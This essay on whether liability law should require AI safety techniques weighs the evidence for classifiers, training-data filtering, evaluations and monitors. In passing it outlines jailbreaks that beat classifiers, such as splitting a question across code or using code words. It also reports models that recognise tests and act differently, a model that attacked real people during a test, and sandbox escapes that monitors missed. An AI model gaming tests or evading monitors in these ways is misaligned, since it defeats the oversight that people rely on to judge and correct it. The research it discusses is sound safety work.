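Before a law requires a safety technique, someone must have measured what it does. Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure harm directly, so they use a proxy, such as how often paid attackers can get dangerous instructions out of a model. A proxy is good enough if better scores reliably go with less harm. Gilead's two-week drug study, for example, was a poor proxy for the effects of years of use.

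The result also has to hold up outside the inventor's own laboratory. Inventors pick the attacks, the scoring rules and the moment to stop testing, and an honest mistake in any of these can make a weak method look strong. Then there is the price. Nobody can weigh a precaution without knowing what it costs to run and how much useful work it blocks. Rivals must also be able to buy the technique or build it. (If one company keeps its method secret, a regulator could still hold others to the same results, but only if they have another way of reaching them.)

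Finally, a safeguard's effect has to last, which is a bigger worry for AI than for most industries. Researchers test an AI safeguard on a particular model against known attacks, but within months the developer may have replaced the model and attackers may have changed their methods.

The amount of evidence needed for a safety technique depends on what the law would require of developers. A duty to consider the technique, like the one in the GDPR, can reasonably begin while the evidence is still limited, but a numerical limit that every developer must meet needs much stronger evidence.

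### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are among the better-documented safeguards against misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were built, starting from a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not discuss. The rules allow it to explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden content, then translated, paraphrased and disguised them. They used these examples to train one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the answer as the model writes it, so that the system can stop partway through a sentence.

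The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that works on nearly every question in a field. The attackers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours by the company's estimate, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some got part of what they wanted.

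That prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a lighter system to block information about chemical weapons and tested it automatically. It refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the small rise in refusals was measured on the lighter system, so a regulator who combined the two results would be describing a system that nobody had tested.

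A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported two ways around the older design. Attackers scattered a forbidden question in harmless-looking pieces through computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. They also had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, whose meaning a classifier could not detect from the answer alone. The Anthropic team then built a classifier that checks each answer together with the question. It worked better but needed 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers.

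They then reduced the computation it needed in stages. First they added a small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, a simple "probe" does the first check using signals the protected model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attack attempts | Real requests refused |
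|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious flaw here if it gets more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older design in the table refused less than the 2025 system because it is a later build. The last row covers an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The refusal rate of one request in 2,000 comes from a month of real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026.

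The evidence that the newer design costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. If attackers had found serious flaws at the same rate as in the older design, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. Expert attackers working outside the reward scheme, with automated tools and much effort, also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe.

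When a safeguard becomes cheaper, the legal position changes even if its benefit stays uncertain. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year running its models, and a classifier has a 50% chance of stopping an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. At the 2025 overhead, the classifier costs $237 million a year, so the Hand formula requires it only if the yearly chance of such an attack is above about 4.7%. At 3.5% of that price, it costs about $8 million, and the threshold falls to roughly 0.17%. The two papers measured different set-ups, so the second price is only a rough guide. But at about that price, a court would not need to decide whether the true chance was 1% or 10%, because the formula would require the classifier either way.

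The British and American governments' AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI have tested various versions by attacking them, but the figures in the table are Anthropic's own. According to the UK government's summary of its institute's first report on AI trends, testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. However, finding a universal jailbreak took several hours, up from minutes for the previous generation of models, and protection varied between companies.

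Rivals can build something similar. Anthropic has published the general method, withholding some details for security, and OpenAI runs its own two-stage system, which first checks whether a conversation touches on a dangerous subject. A developer that hosts a highly capable model without comparable protection against requests for help with weapons would therefore have trouble calling the technique immature. But the evidence doesn't yet support a fixed requirement such as "block 95% of jailbreaks", because the percentage depends heavily on which jailbreaks the tester tries.

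### Filtering what a model learns

Classifiers protect only models that the developer runs. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the classifier off. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on new text until its built-in refusals disappear. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could undo the existing protections for downloadable models. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

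Their filter used a list of key terms from about 24,000 biology documents. Any training document containing at least two of those terms went to a small classifier, which determined whether to remove it. A stricter version removed all such documents without using the classifier, which cut 8 to 9% of the total. The team then trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

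O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they removed the questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question, and added a harder format that didn't show the choices together.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on the weapons-related questions, scoring no better than chance in the harder format. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the filtered-out material, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood. Circuit breaking, a competing technique that disrupts how a trained model processes dangerous subjects, soon failed even when the researchers fine-tuned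 the model on harmless text.

Filtering's strong points are its low computing needs and its availability. It used less than 1% of the computing that training did, and O'Brien and colleagues have released their code and models. But a developer that has already trained a model would need far more computing, because it would have to retrain the model on the filtered data.

The evidence that filtering reduces harm is weaker. Knowing biology facts is far from being able to help someone make a weapon, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a serious group could easily exceed that. The filtered models could also use dangerous information well when the researchers supplied it, as a search tool would. Adding circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood an attack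 that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

Nobody outside the large companies can check whether filtering training data works as well on leading models. Several developers mentioned in 2025 that they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it removed or how it evaluated the result. For now, the research supports a duty to consider filtering before each major training run. That duty should be strongest for developers who publish their model weights, since they have few other protections that a user can't remove.

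### Tests that models recognise

Regulators would use evaluations to judge every other technique, so a fault in evaluations affects the rest. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost none to nearly American levels within a few months.

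The 96% figure doesn't show that the results were wrong, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Other experiments suggest that test results are sometimes wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick trial, presented as tentative, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that invited cheating. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%.

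Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its score, and giving it a false purpose lowered it. A poor result may therefore mean that the model misunderstood what the test was for.

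Developers know that awareness of being tested can affect a model's behaviour, but they haven't measured the effect well. Anthropic's own audits found that this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

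How much a court can infer from a passed safety test depends on how often the test catches dangerous models. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 80% of those models without ever failing a safe one. Once a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose that dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them. A pass then leaves the chance at about 8%, and the developer has learned very little. In both cases, a failed test shows that the model is dangerous, because safe models never fail.

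Hsu and Arnesen's results imply that real tests sometimes fail models that are safe, but there is good reason to take failures seriously. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes reruns of the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appeared to think that nothing was real.

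A bad result on a safety test should usually count as notice of a danger, which the developer ignores at its own risk, but a good result is a poor defence. This difference matters most for tests of what a model tends to do. Tests of what a model can do have a different weakness, since a model may seem to have a skill when it has only exploited a loophole in the task. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

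Testing is still useful, and a law could reasonably require developers to run good evaluations and report how they checked the results. OpenAI recommends that such reports explain how the evaluators looked for cheating and for refusals that hide what a model can do. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, suggest supplementing written tests, which a model may recognise as tests, with real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. It concedes that each has shortcomings, so a statute that made any one of them a complete defence would rely on it more than OpenAI does.

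### Techniques that lose their force

Safety techniques can become less effective without anyone changing them. The older classifiers were the same in 2026 as in 2025, but attackers had learned to use code words to get past them. Evaluations become less useful as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested. Similarly, reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works helps an overseer only as long as that text reveals what the model is doing.

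Monitoring programs that watch a model's actions have also become less effective. UK AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, sealed environments that limit what an AI agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The version tested had its safety protections switched off but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

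If models improve faster than monitors, a developer could use the best available monitor every year, fully comply with a rule that requires the best current technique, and still catch a smaller share of dangerous actions each year. Such rules assume that this year's best technique is at least as good as last year's, which is nearly always true in pollution control. The American nuclear rule avoids this problem by also requiring adequate protection, whatever the state of technology.

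A decline in a safety technique's effectiveness should also increase the developer's duty to take other precautions. Under the Hand formula, a developer may eventually stop paying for a monitor that catches less. But the danger that the monitor used to contain is still there, so other precautions become worth more. The developer might have to limit what its agents can reach, or have people approve risky actions, even though it could reasonably have done without either a year earlier.

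### Why not wait for better evidence?

The law would rarely require any technique if it waited for one that nobody could fault. Other fields have long required imperfect methods. The US Congress required front airbags in new cars from the late 1990s, although early ones killed some children and small adults in minor crashes. The regulator responded by allowing less forceful airbags and later required better ones. OSHA also set a lead limit that relied partly on a process still in the laboratory.

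Several imperfect methods can also work well together, which is why O'Brien and colleagues recommend defence in depth. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their larger classifier made fairly different mistakes, which is partly why the pair worked better than either alone. A court that assessed each layer separately could find none reliable enough to require, even if the combination was.

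Waiting for certainty also rewards delay, because a developer that never tests a method can truthfully say that nobody has proved it works on its models. One answer is to follow the cotton-dust ruling, which let OSHA act on the best evidence it could get.

The comparison with airbags is weaker in one respect. Cars crash every day, so regulators soon learned whom airbags saved and whom they killed, and could correct the rule. If a law requires a safeguard against AI-assisted biological attacks, years may pass without an attack, whether or not the safeguard works. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work. Regular attempts by outside testers to break the safeguards can partly replace accident records, as they did for the classifiers.

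The risk of requiring a technique too early also differs between techniques. If a cheap classifier stops fewer attacks than its makers hoped, developers will have spent a little money and blocked some legitimate chemistry questions. Misplaced trust in an evaluation could do much more damage, because a developer might release a model it would otherwise have held back.

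## Would a rising standard discourage safety research?

A law that requires a safety technique can affect whether anyone pays to develop the next one. This was one of Justice Groban's worries in the Gilead case, and in *Ortiz* the International Center for Law & Economics similarly objected to liability based on the timing of innovation. These objections are stronger if the duty of care rises automatically, because a developer's own discovery could then tighten its obligations without anyone deciding that it should.

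### The ratchet effect

Soviet planners paid factory managers a bonus for beating a production target, then used the results to set the next target. Managers learned to beat their targets only slightly and to hide how much more they could produce. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It can arise whenever good performance leads to a tougher standard, even if that standard can later fall.

Suppose a manager earns $100 for each unit above a target, and the planner sets next year's target equal to this year's output. An extra unit earns the manager $100 now but costs $100 next year. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth about $91 today, so the manager gains only $9 from the extra unit. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the general case in 1980. If the planner raises the target by a fraction λ of the excess output, and r is the discount rate, the effective bonus is the stated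 bonus multiplied by r/(r + λ). The manager keeps 9% of the bonus in the example, where λ is 1, but would keep half if λ were 0.1. A standard that catches up slowly therefore preserves more of the incentive to improve.

The effect also depends on whose performance sets the target. If five firms share a target equal to their average output in the previous year, an extra unit from one of them raises the target by a fifth of a unit. That firm earns $100 from the extra unit and loses $20 the following year, while its four rivals lose $80 between them. But if the target equals the best performer's output, an extra unit from the leader raises its own target by a full unit.

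AI developers can be worse off than the factory manager, because they usually get no reward for exceeding the legal standard. As Weil pointed out, a careful developer such as Heron pays nothing for the $10 million of harm a year that its chatbot may still cause. Suppose Heron's researchers could invent a filter that costs $2 million a year to run and prevents $3 million of harm, a net gain to society of $1 million a year. Heron would pay for the research and then have to spend $2 million a year on the filter or risk a finding of negligence. Under strict liability, Heron would already be paying for the $10 million of harm. The filter would cut its total bill to $9 million, so Heron would gain as much as society does.

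This is one reason why strict liability often encourages safety research more than negligence does in economic models. De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, reach that result for a manufacturer that can invest in making autonomous cars safer. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* reaches a more qualified result, using a model with one firm that innovates and one that doesn't. In that model, negligence works better if the regulator acts before the firms and the innovation mainly makes prevention cheaper. Strict liability works better if the innovation greatly reduces the chance of an accident, or if the regulator follows the firms, as it would if the standard rose automatically.

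Heron can't avoid the filter for long, though, if others are working on the same problem. Once a university publishes it, Heron will probably have to run it anyway, and will have lost the chance to design a version that suits its own models. So the inventor's penalty matters most for discoveries that only one or two companies could make.

### Should the law go easier on firms that adopt?

Most developers will adopt far more techniques than they invent. *Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2014) studies accidents in which the injurer, the victim or both can switch to a new technology at a cost that courts cannot verify. For an AI developer, that cost might include engineers' time, a postponed release or a less capable model. If courts knew the cost, they could find a firm negligent for not switching when the benefits were greater. Even without knowing it, they can see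 which technology a firm used and how much care it took, so they can require different levels of care from firms that switched and firms that didn't.

Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni show that the court should deliberately set the standard above or below the level that would otherwise be ideal, depending on whether the new technology reduces or increases expected harm. A simplified version of the problem shows why. Suppose a careful firm spends x₀ on precautions with the old technology and leaves expected harm of H₀. With the new technology, these become x₁ and H₁, and switching costs k. A firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it switches only if

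k < x₀ − x₁.

Society benefits from the switch if

k < (x₀ − x₁) + (H₀ − H₁).

The firm ignores the last term, the change in harm to other people.

If the old technology requires $5 million of care and leaves $10 million of harm, while the new one requires $4 million and leaves $6 million, a firm will switch only if switching costs less than $1 million. Society would benefit at any switching cost up to $5 million. The court can narrow this gap by requiring less care from firms that switch. If it accepts $3 million of care from them, and harm rises by $1.3 million, firms with switching costs of up to $2 million will adopt the new technology. The lower standard wastes $300,000 a year for each firm that would have switched anyway, but a firm with a switching cost of $1.5 million now switches, which saves society $3.2 million. Requiring more care from firms that keep the old technology would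 also encourage them to switch.

Firms are instead too willing to adopt a technology that saves them money but leaves more harm. Imagine an automated monitor that replaces human reviewers, cutting the cost of care from $5 million to $1 million while harm rises from $10 million to $12 million. Society benefits only if switching costs less than $2 million, but firms will switch for anything less than $4 million. The court should then demand extra care from firms that use the monitor.

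An earlier version of the paper, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni's *Innovative Negligence Rules* (2013), adds that standards should depend mainly on the safety a firm achieves rather than how much it spends, so a firm that finds a cheaper way to reach the same result keeps the saving. The 2013 version also recommends strict liability where injurers can use the technology that reduces harm, and negligence where victims can use it.

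A court could rarely calculate how much leniency to give an AI developer, because it would need the same estimates of harm that are missing elsewhere. It is still useful to know that the standard should lean toward leniency. The law makes a better evaluation more expensive to adopt if a developer that adopts it must then fix every small fault it reveals, while a rival with a worse evaluation has nothing to fix.

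### Smog controls in California

In 1960 California passed a law that came close to raising a standard automatically. Once a state board had tested and certified two pollution-control devices for cars, new cars sold in the state had to carry one after a notice period. This gave carmakers a shared reason to develop such devices slowly, because the obligation would never begin if neither they nor any outsider developed a good one.

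In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under antitrust law, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls. They had agreed in 1955 to share their patents in the field without royalties, so no company could earn much by being first. The government said they had also agreed to install new devices only on dates that all of them accepted.

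The companies settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing. They promised not to restrict each other's work on pollution controls and to license their existing patents without royalties. The government therefore never had to prove a conspiracy, but an earlier episode suggests that the carmakers could move faster than they said. They had told California that exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the board certified four devices from independent companies, which made exhaust controls compulsory on the 1966 models. Within a few months, the carmakers announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own systems.

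The independent companies broke the deadlock because they stood to profit from the requirement that the carmakers wanted to postpone. AI also has plenty of outside researchers, many of whom can build filters or evaluations without a leading developer's help. They are much less likely to invent a new way to train the most capable models, which they can't afford to build and usually can't inspect. An automatic trigger would therefore be least vulnerable to the carmakers' alleged tactic when outsiders can develop the technique, and most vulnerable when the technique is a training method.

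### The cost of departing from custom

A better precaution can also be legally risky simply because it is unfamiliar. In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that courts put innovators at a disadvantage and favour imitators when they judge conduct by custom and conventional technology.

In their example, a doctor named Jane invents a new way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. Her method causes permanent spinal damage in 2% of patients, while the customary treatment causes it in 5% and costs the same. Among 1,000 patients, her method would injure 20 instead of 50. But doctors who use the customary treatment may be able to defeat every lawsuit, whereas Jane may have to compensate all 20 of her injured patients. At $1 million each, she would owe $20 million even though her method is safer.

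Rules of evidence can make an innovator's position worse. Some American states exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, and testimony about a new method usually does. Parchomovsky and Stein expect tort law to discourage some innovation, but not all of it. Some inventors would develop and even patent an idea but never sell it, because liability begins only when people use it. Others would confine themselves to small improvements on familiar methods.

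Parchomovsky and Stein propose two remedies. Courts could stop giving custom any special status and compare costs and benefits directly. The law would lose some predictability, but they think the benefits of a single medical invention could outweigh that loss. Alternatively, courts could keep the custom rules and give innovations the same status as customary practice.

Henderson, in *Tort vs. Technology*, takes a more favourable view of American tort law. Courts do not use hindsight to decide whether innovators were negligent, and innovators outside product liability largely escape strict liability. Courts also generally refuse to find a whole category of product, such as trampolines, defectively designed. Henderson thinks this last rule especially protects disruptive innovation, which replaces an existing technology instead of improving it.

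These protections would not help Jane much. A rule against hindsight does nothing for her because she already knows that her method injures 2% of patients. Her problem is that a jury may compare her method with the wrong alternative. Henderson also concedes that, because negligence law is uncertain, it operates partly like strict liability in practice. He answers the complaint that liability for unknown dangers could ruin innovators better than the complaint about custom.

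A rising standard might reduce the legal risk of departing from custom. If courts recognised Jane's method as soon as good evidence supported it, doctors who kept using the older treatment would lose their protection. But the required technique would then become the new custom, and the next inventor would face the same problem. Suppose the law requires a particular content filter, and a developer replaces it with a different safeguard that lets through half as many attacks. If one of the remaining attacks causes harm, the developer will have to explain why it removed the required filter.

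For now, AI developers have fewer settled customs to depart from than doctors do. Choi's proposal to hold developers to customary care would discourage such departures more strongly, although his allowance for minority schools of thought would soften that effect.

### The SawStop table saw

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer and woodworker with a doctorate in physics, invented a table saw whose blade stops when it touches skin. The saw runs a small electrical signal through the blade. Contact with skin changes the signal, which triggers a spring that drives an aluminium brake into the teeth and stops the blade within about five thousandths of a second. The user usually gets a nick instead of losing a finger.

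Gass offered the technology to the big saw makers, but none of them adopted it, so his company, SawStop, began selling its own saws in 2004. SawStop later alleged in *SD3 v. Black & Decker* that the manufacturers had agreed in 2001 not to license the technology because they feared that if even one company used it, a jury would blame the rest for leaving it out. On this account, the possibility of a higher legal standard gave the industry a reason to reject a safety device.

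A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 2015 a federal appeals court revived the boycott claim, holding only that SawStop had alleged enough to proceed. The courts later decided that SawStop had sued too late, so no court ruled on whether the boycott happened. The manufacturers also had ordinary commercial reasons for refusing. The device made saws more expensive, and a false alarm ruined the brake and often the blade.

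Staying together did not fully protect the saw makers. Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand in 2005 on a cheap Ryobi saw without the technology. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies*, a Boston jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict the next year. The manufacturer argued that his claim amounted to an attack on almost every table saw on the market, much like the attacks on whole product categories that Henderson describes. The court disagreed because Osorio had challenged one saw's design and offered evidence of an alternative. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, following industry custom was not a complete defence. But other juries sided with saw makers, so the verdict did not create a general duty to fit the device.

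Gass had also asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2003 to require such protection. Contact with table saw blades sends about 30,000 Americans a year to emergency departments. In 2017 the commission proposed a rule that would have limited how deeply a saw could cut a test probe, whatever technology the maker used. It revised the proposal in 2023 and withdrew it in 2025 without issuing a final rule.

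Patents were a large part of the dispute. The proposed rule set a performance standard, so in theory any technology could meet it. But when Bosch introduced a competing saw in 2015, SawStop sued, and an American trade agency blocked imports of the saw after finding that it infringed SawStop's patents. Critics could reasonably say the rule would hand one company control of the market. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up an important patent if the rule took effect. A regulator considering a patented AI safeguard would do better to settle the licence terms before making it compulsory.

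### Reasons not to look

A developer willing to invent safeguards may still prefer not to know how dangerous its existing models are. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. Test results can help a victim prove that a product caused the harm. They can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

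The same records can help the company prove it was careful. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a family blames ChatGPT for encouraging their teenage son to kill himself. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. OpenAI couldn't make that defence if it had run no tests. But a company whose tests reveal a serious problem that it can't quickly fix has created evidence for its opponents.

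Economists have found that a firm's incentive to test for danger depends on how courts define negligence. *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) reviews earlier work by the economist Steven Shavell on a firm that can pay for laboratory tests to find out whether its activity is dangerous. If a court judges the firm by what it knew, the firm has the wrong incentive to test. Its incentives are right if the court asks what a firm would have done after running all the tests worth running. Courts already aim for something like this when they ask what a reasonable developer should have foreseen. But for a new kind of AI risk, the court may need the developer's own staff to tell it which tests were worth running.

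Strict liability also gives the right incentives in Shavell's model, but Ramakrishnan doubts that it would in practice. Juries can still award higher damages against a company that knew of a danger. And a company that must pay for any harm its product causes has an even stronger reason to avoid evidence of causation. For example, if a developer hosts a model, its logs may link the model to a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, victims will often struggle to show which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a court can at least consider the riskier form of release when deciding whether the developer was negligent.

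Goeschl and Pfrommer argue for negligence on different grounds: some dangers become apparent only when many people use a technology. In their model, nobody knows at first whether the technology is harmful. If enough people use it in the first period, everyone learns the answer by the second. Strict liability can deter so many people that society never finds out. A demanding negligence standard can limit use to those who would benefit most, and everyone else then learns from their experience. A limited release of a medical chatbot might work this way, since bad advice would soon show up. A limited release would be a poor way to learn about AI-assisted biological attacks, because the first evidence could be a catastrophe.

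Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures might add penalties when a developer wrongfully causes harm that it failed to investigate or disclose, or when it never employed independent investigators. One of his options resembles an automatic rise in the duty of care. A company might face extra damages, and its directors personal liability, if it wrongfully caused a catastrophe that it could plausibly have prevented by using a precaution that at least one comparable developer used. But the penalty would apply only after a catastrophe, so developers would not have to copy every experiment their rivals tried.

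He does not think such penalties would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and must empower independent parties to check their work. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation of AI might be premature, but he now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. Truly independent investigators would be hard to find, because former employees of the leading companies founded many of the outside testing groups, and those groups depend on the companies for access to models.

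Lawsuits also uncover information that companies would have kept private. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls. His main concern is that AI companies, unlike makers of cars or chemicals, face no regulator that compels them to test. That concern applies less to developers covered by Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, who must evaluate their most capable models whether or not the results would help a plaintiff. Even when testing is compulsory, a developer can choose an easy test, so outsiders must be able to repeat or challenge it.

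### What happened when liability increased

Few researchers have measured how liability affects innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. At the average level in their sample, liability costs raised firms' research intensity (usually measured as research spending relative to sales) by 15 percent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with firms redesigning products to make them safer.

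*Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, a Brookings article by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, describes a study that compared insurance costs with research spending at large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. The result is evidence against the claim that any increase in liability discourages research. It is weaker evidence about young companies, and AI developers don't have a long record of claims to show whether their expected liability is moderate or extreme.

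Galasso and Luo's own studies use sudden changes, which makes it easier to separate the effect of liability from other differences between firms. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the change was a set of American state laws that limited what injured patients could win from doctors and other health care providers. Galasso and Luo compared medical-device patenting across states and years. In a draft of the paper, they estimate that caps on damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses reduced patenting in medical instruments by roughly 14 percent.

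Less liability led to less innovation in medical devices. Doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that help them avoid mistakes, and this demand seems to have outweighed any chilling effect of liability. Innovation fell most in the fields of medicine where patients were most likely to sue. But the number of highest-quality patents didn't change, so fear of lawsuits may encourage ordinary improvements more than breakthroughs.

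This finding could carry over to businesses that use AI. A hospital liable for a chatbot's mistakes has a reason to pay for a safer model or a better monitor, which gives developers a reason to build one. The effect would be weaker for risks to strangers, unless the hospital or the developer expects to pay for that harm too.

The medical implant industry had the opposite experience. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt in 1990, patients filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of polymer suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

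Galasso and Luo (2024), in *How Does Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, whose makers could still buy the materials. Implant patenting fell about 35 percent below the level it would have reached if it had kept pace with patenting for the other devices. They found no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting of polymers, so most of the damage was to the suppliers' customers, the implant makers.

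Like DuPont, large AI developers sell a general-purpose input to thousands of smaller companies and often know little about how each one uses it. If courts held them responsible for every misuse, they might keep improving their models but refuse to serve medical start-ups or security researchers, including people who build safety tools. But they can monitor their customers more closely than a polymer supplier could, and might restrict a few risky uses without abandoning a whole field.

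Even without new liability, customers can also push firms to innovate. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation in CT scans of the brain. Investigators and courts blamed hospitals' settings and cleared the manufacturers. Yet after wide press coverage, patent applications related to radiation safety rose by more than 100 percent from 2005–09 to 2010–15, relative to other types of radiation diagnostic technology. The big manufacturers also revived a long-shelved way of constructing images that could cut doses by as much as 80 to 90 percent in some uses. Doctors had shown little interest in it because it was slower and changed how the images looked.

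AI companies may likewise have unused safety methods that customers would value after a scandal. But hospitals could compare scanners by dose, whereas buyers of AI systems have no similar measure for most dangers. Many of these buyers also would not be among the victims of a serious attack.

More recently, Galasso and Luo studied what happens after product liability litigation over medical devices. According to the Cato Institute's summary, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), any chilling effect was temporary and limited to the types of product involved in the lawsuits, patenting did not fall, and safety improved.

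All these studies concern changes in liability or in people's awareness of risk. None tests a standard that rises in response to a firm's own inventions, and a firm can face heavy liability even under a fixed standard. The studies weaken the general claim that liability stifles research, but the ratchet effect could still occur in an industry where moderate liability encourages research overall.

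### When the leader gains

A firm that already meets a stricter standard may want the law to impose it on everyone else. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose Heron can run a new filter for $2 million a year, while each of its four rivals would have to spend $6 million to get the same protection by other means. If only Heron adds the protection, it spends $2 million a year more than its rivals. If the law requires every firm to provide the same protection, each rival spends $4 million a year more than Heron.

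Heron might do better still by licensing the filter. If each of its four rivals paid Heron $3 million a year and could run the filter for $2 million, each would save $1 million and Heron would earn $12 million a year. Heron would then earn more from the higher standard than it spent on the research that raised it. California's independent device makers had this kind of incentive, and so did Gass when he asked for a federal rule.

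Large companies may be especially well placed to benefit. Galasso and Luo found that the biggest makers of CT scanners applied for more radiation-safety patents and introduced low-dose products sooner, probably because they could recover the cost across many products and customers. They add that a few dominant firms can agree on new safety standards more easily than a fragmented industry can. The smog case suggests that such firms might also find it easier to agree to delay.

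A leader's support for a stricter standard is weak evidence that the standard is good. Heron would prefer a rule that its own filter can meet cheaply but a rival's equally safe method would fail. A performance standard would reduce this problem if independent testers checked whether each method met it.

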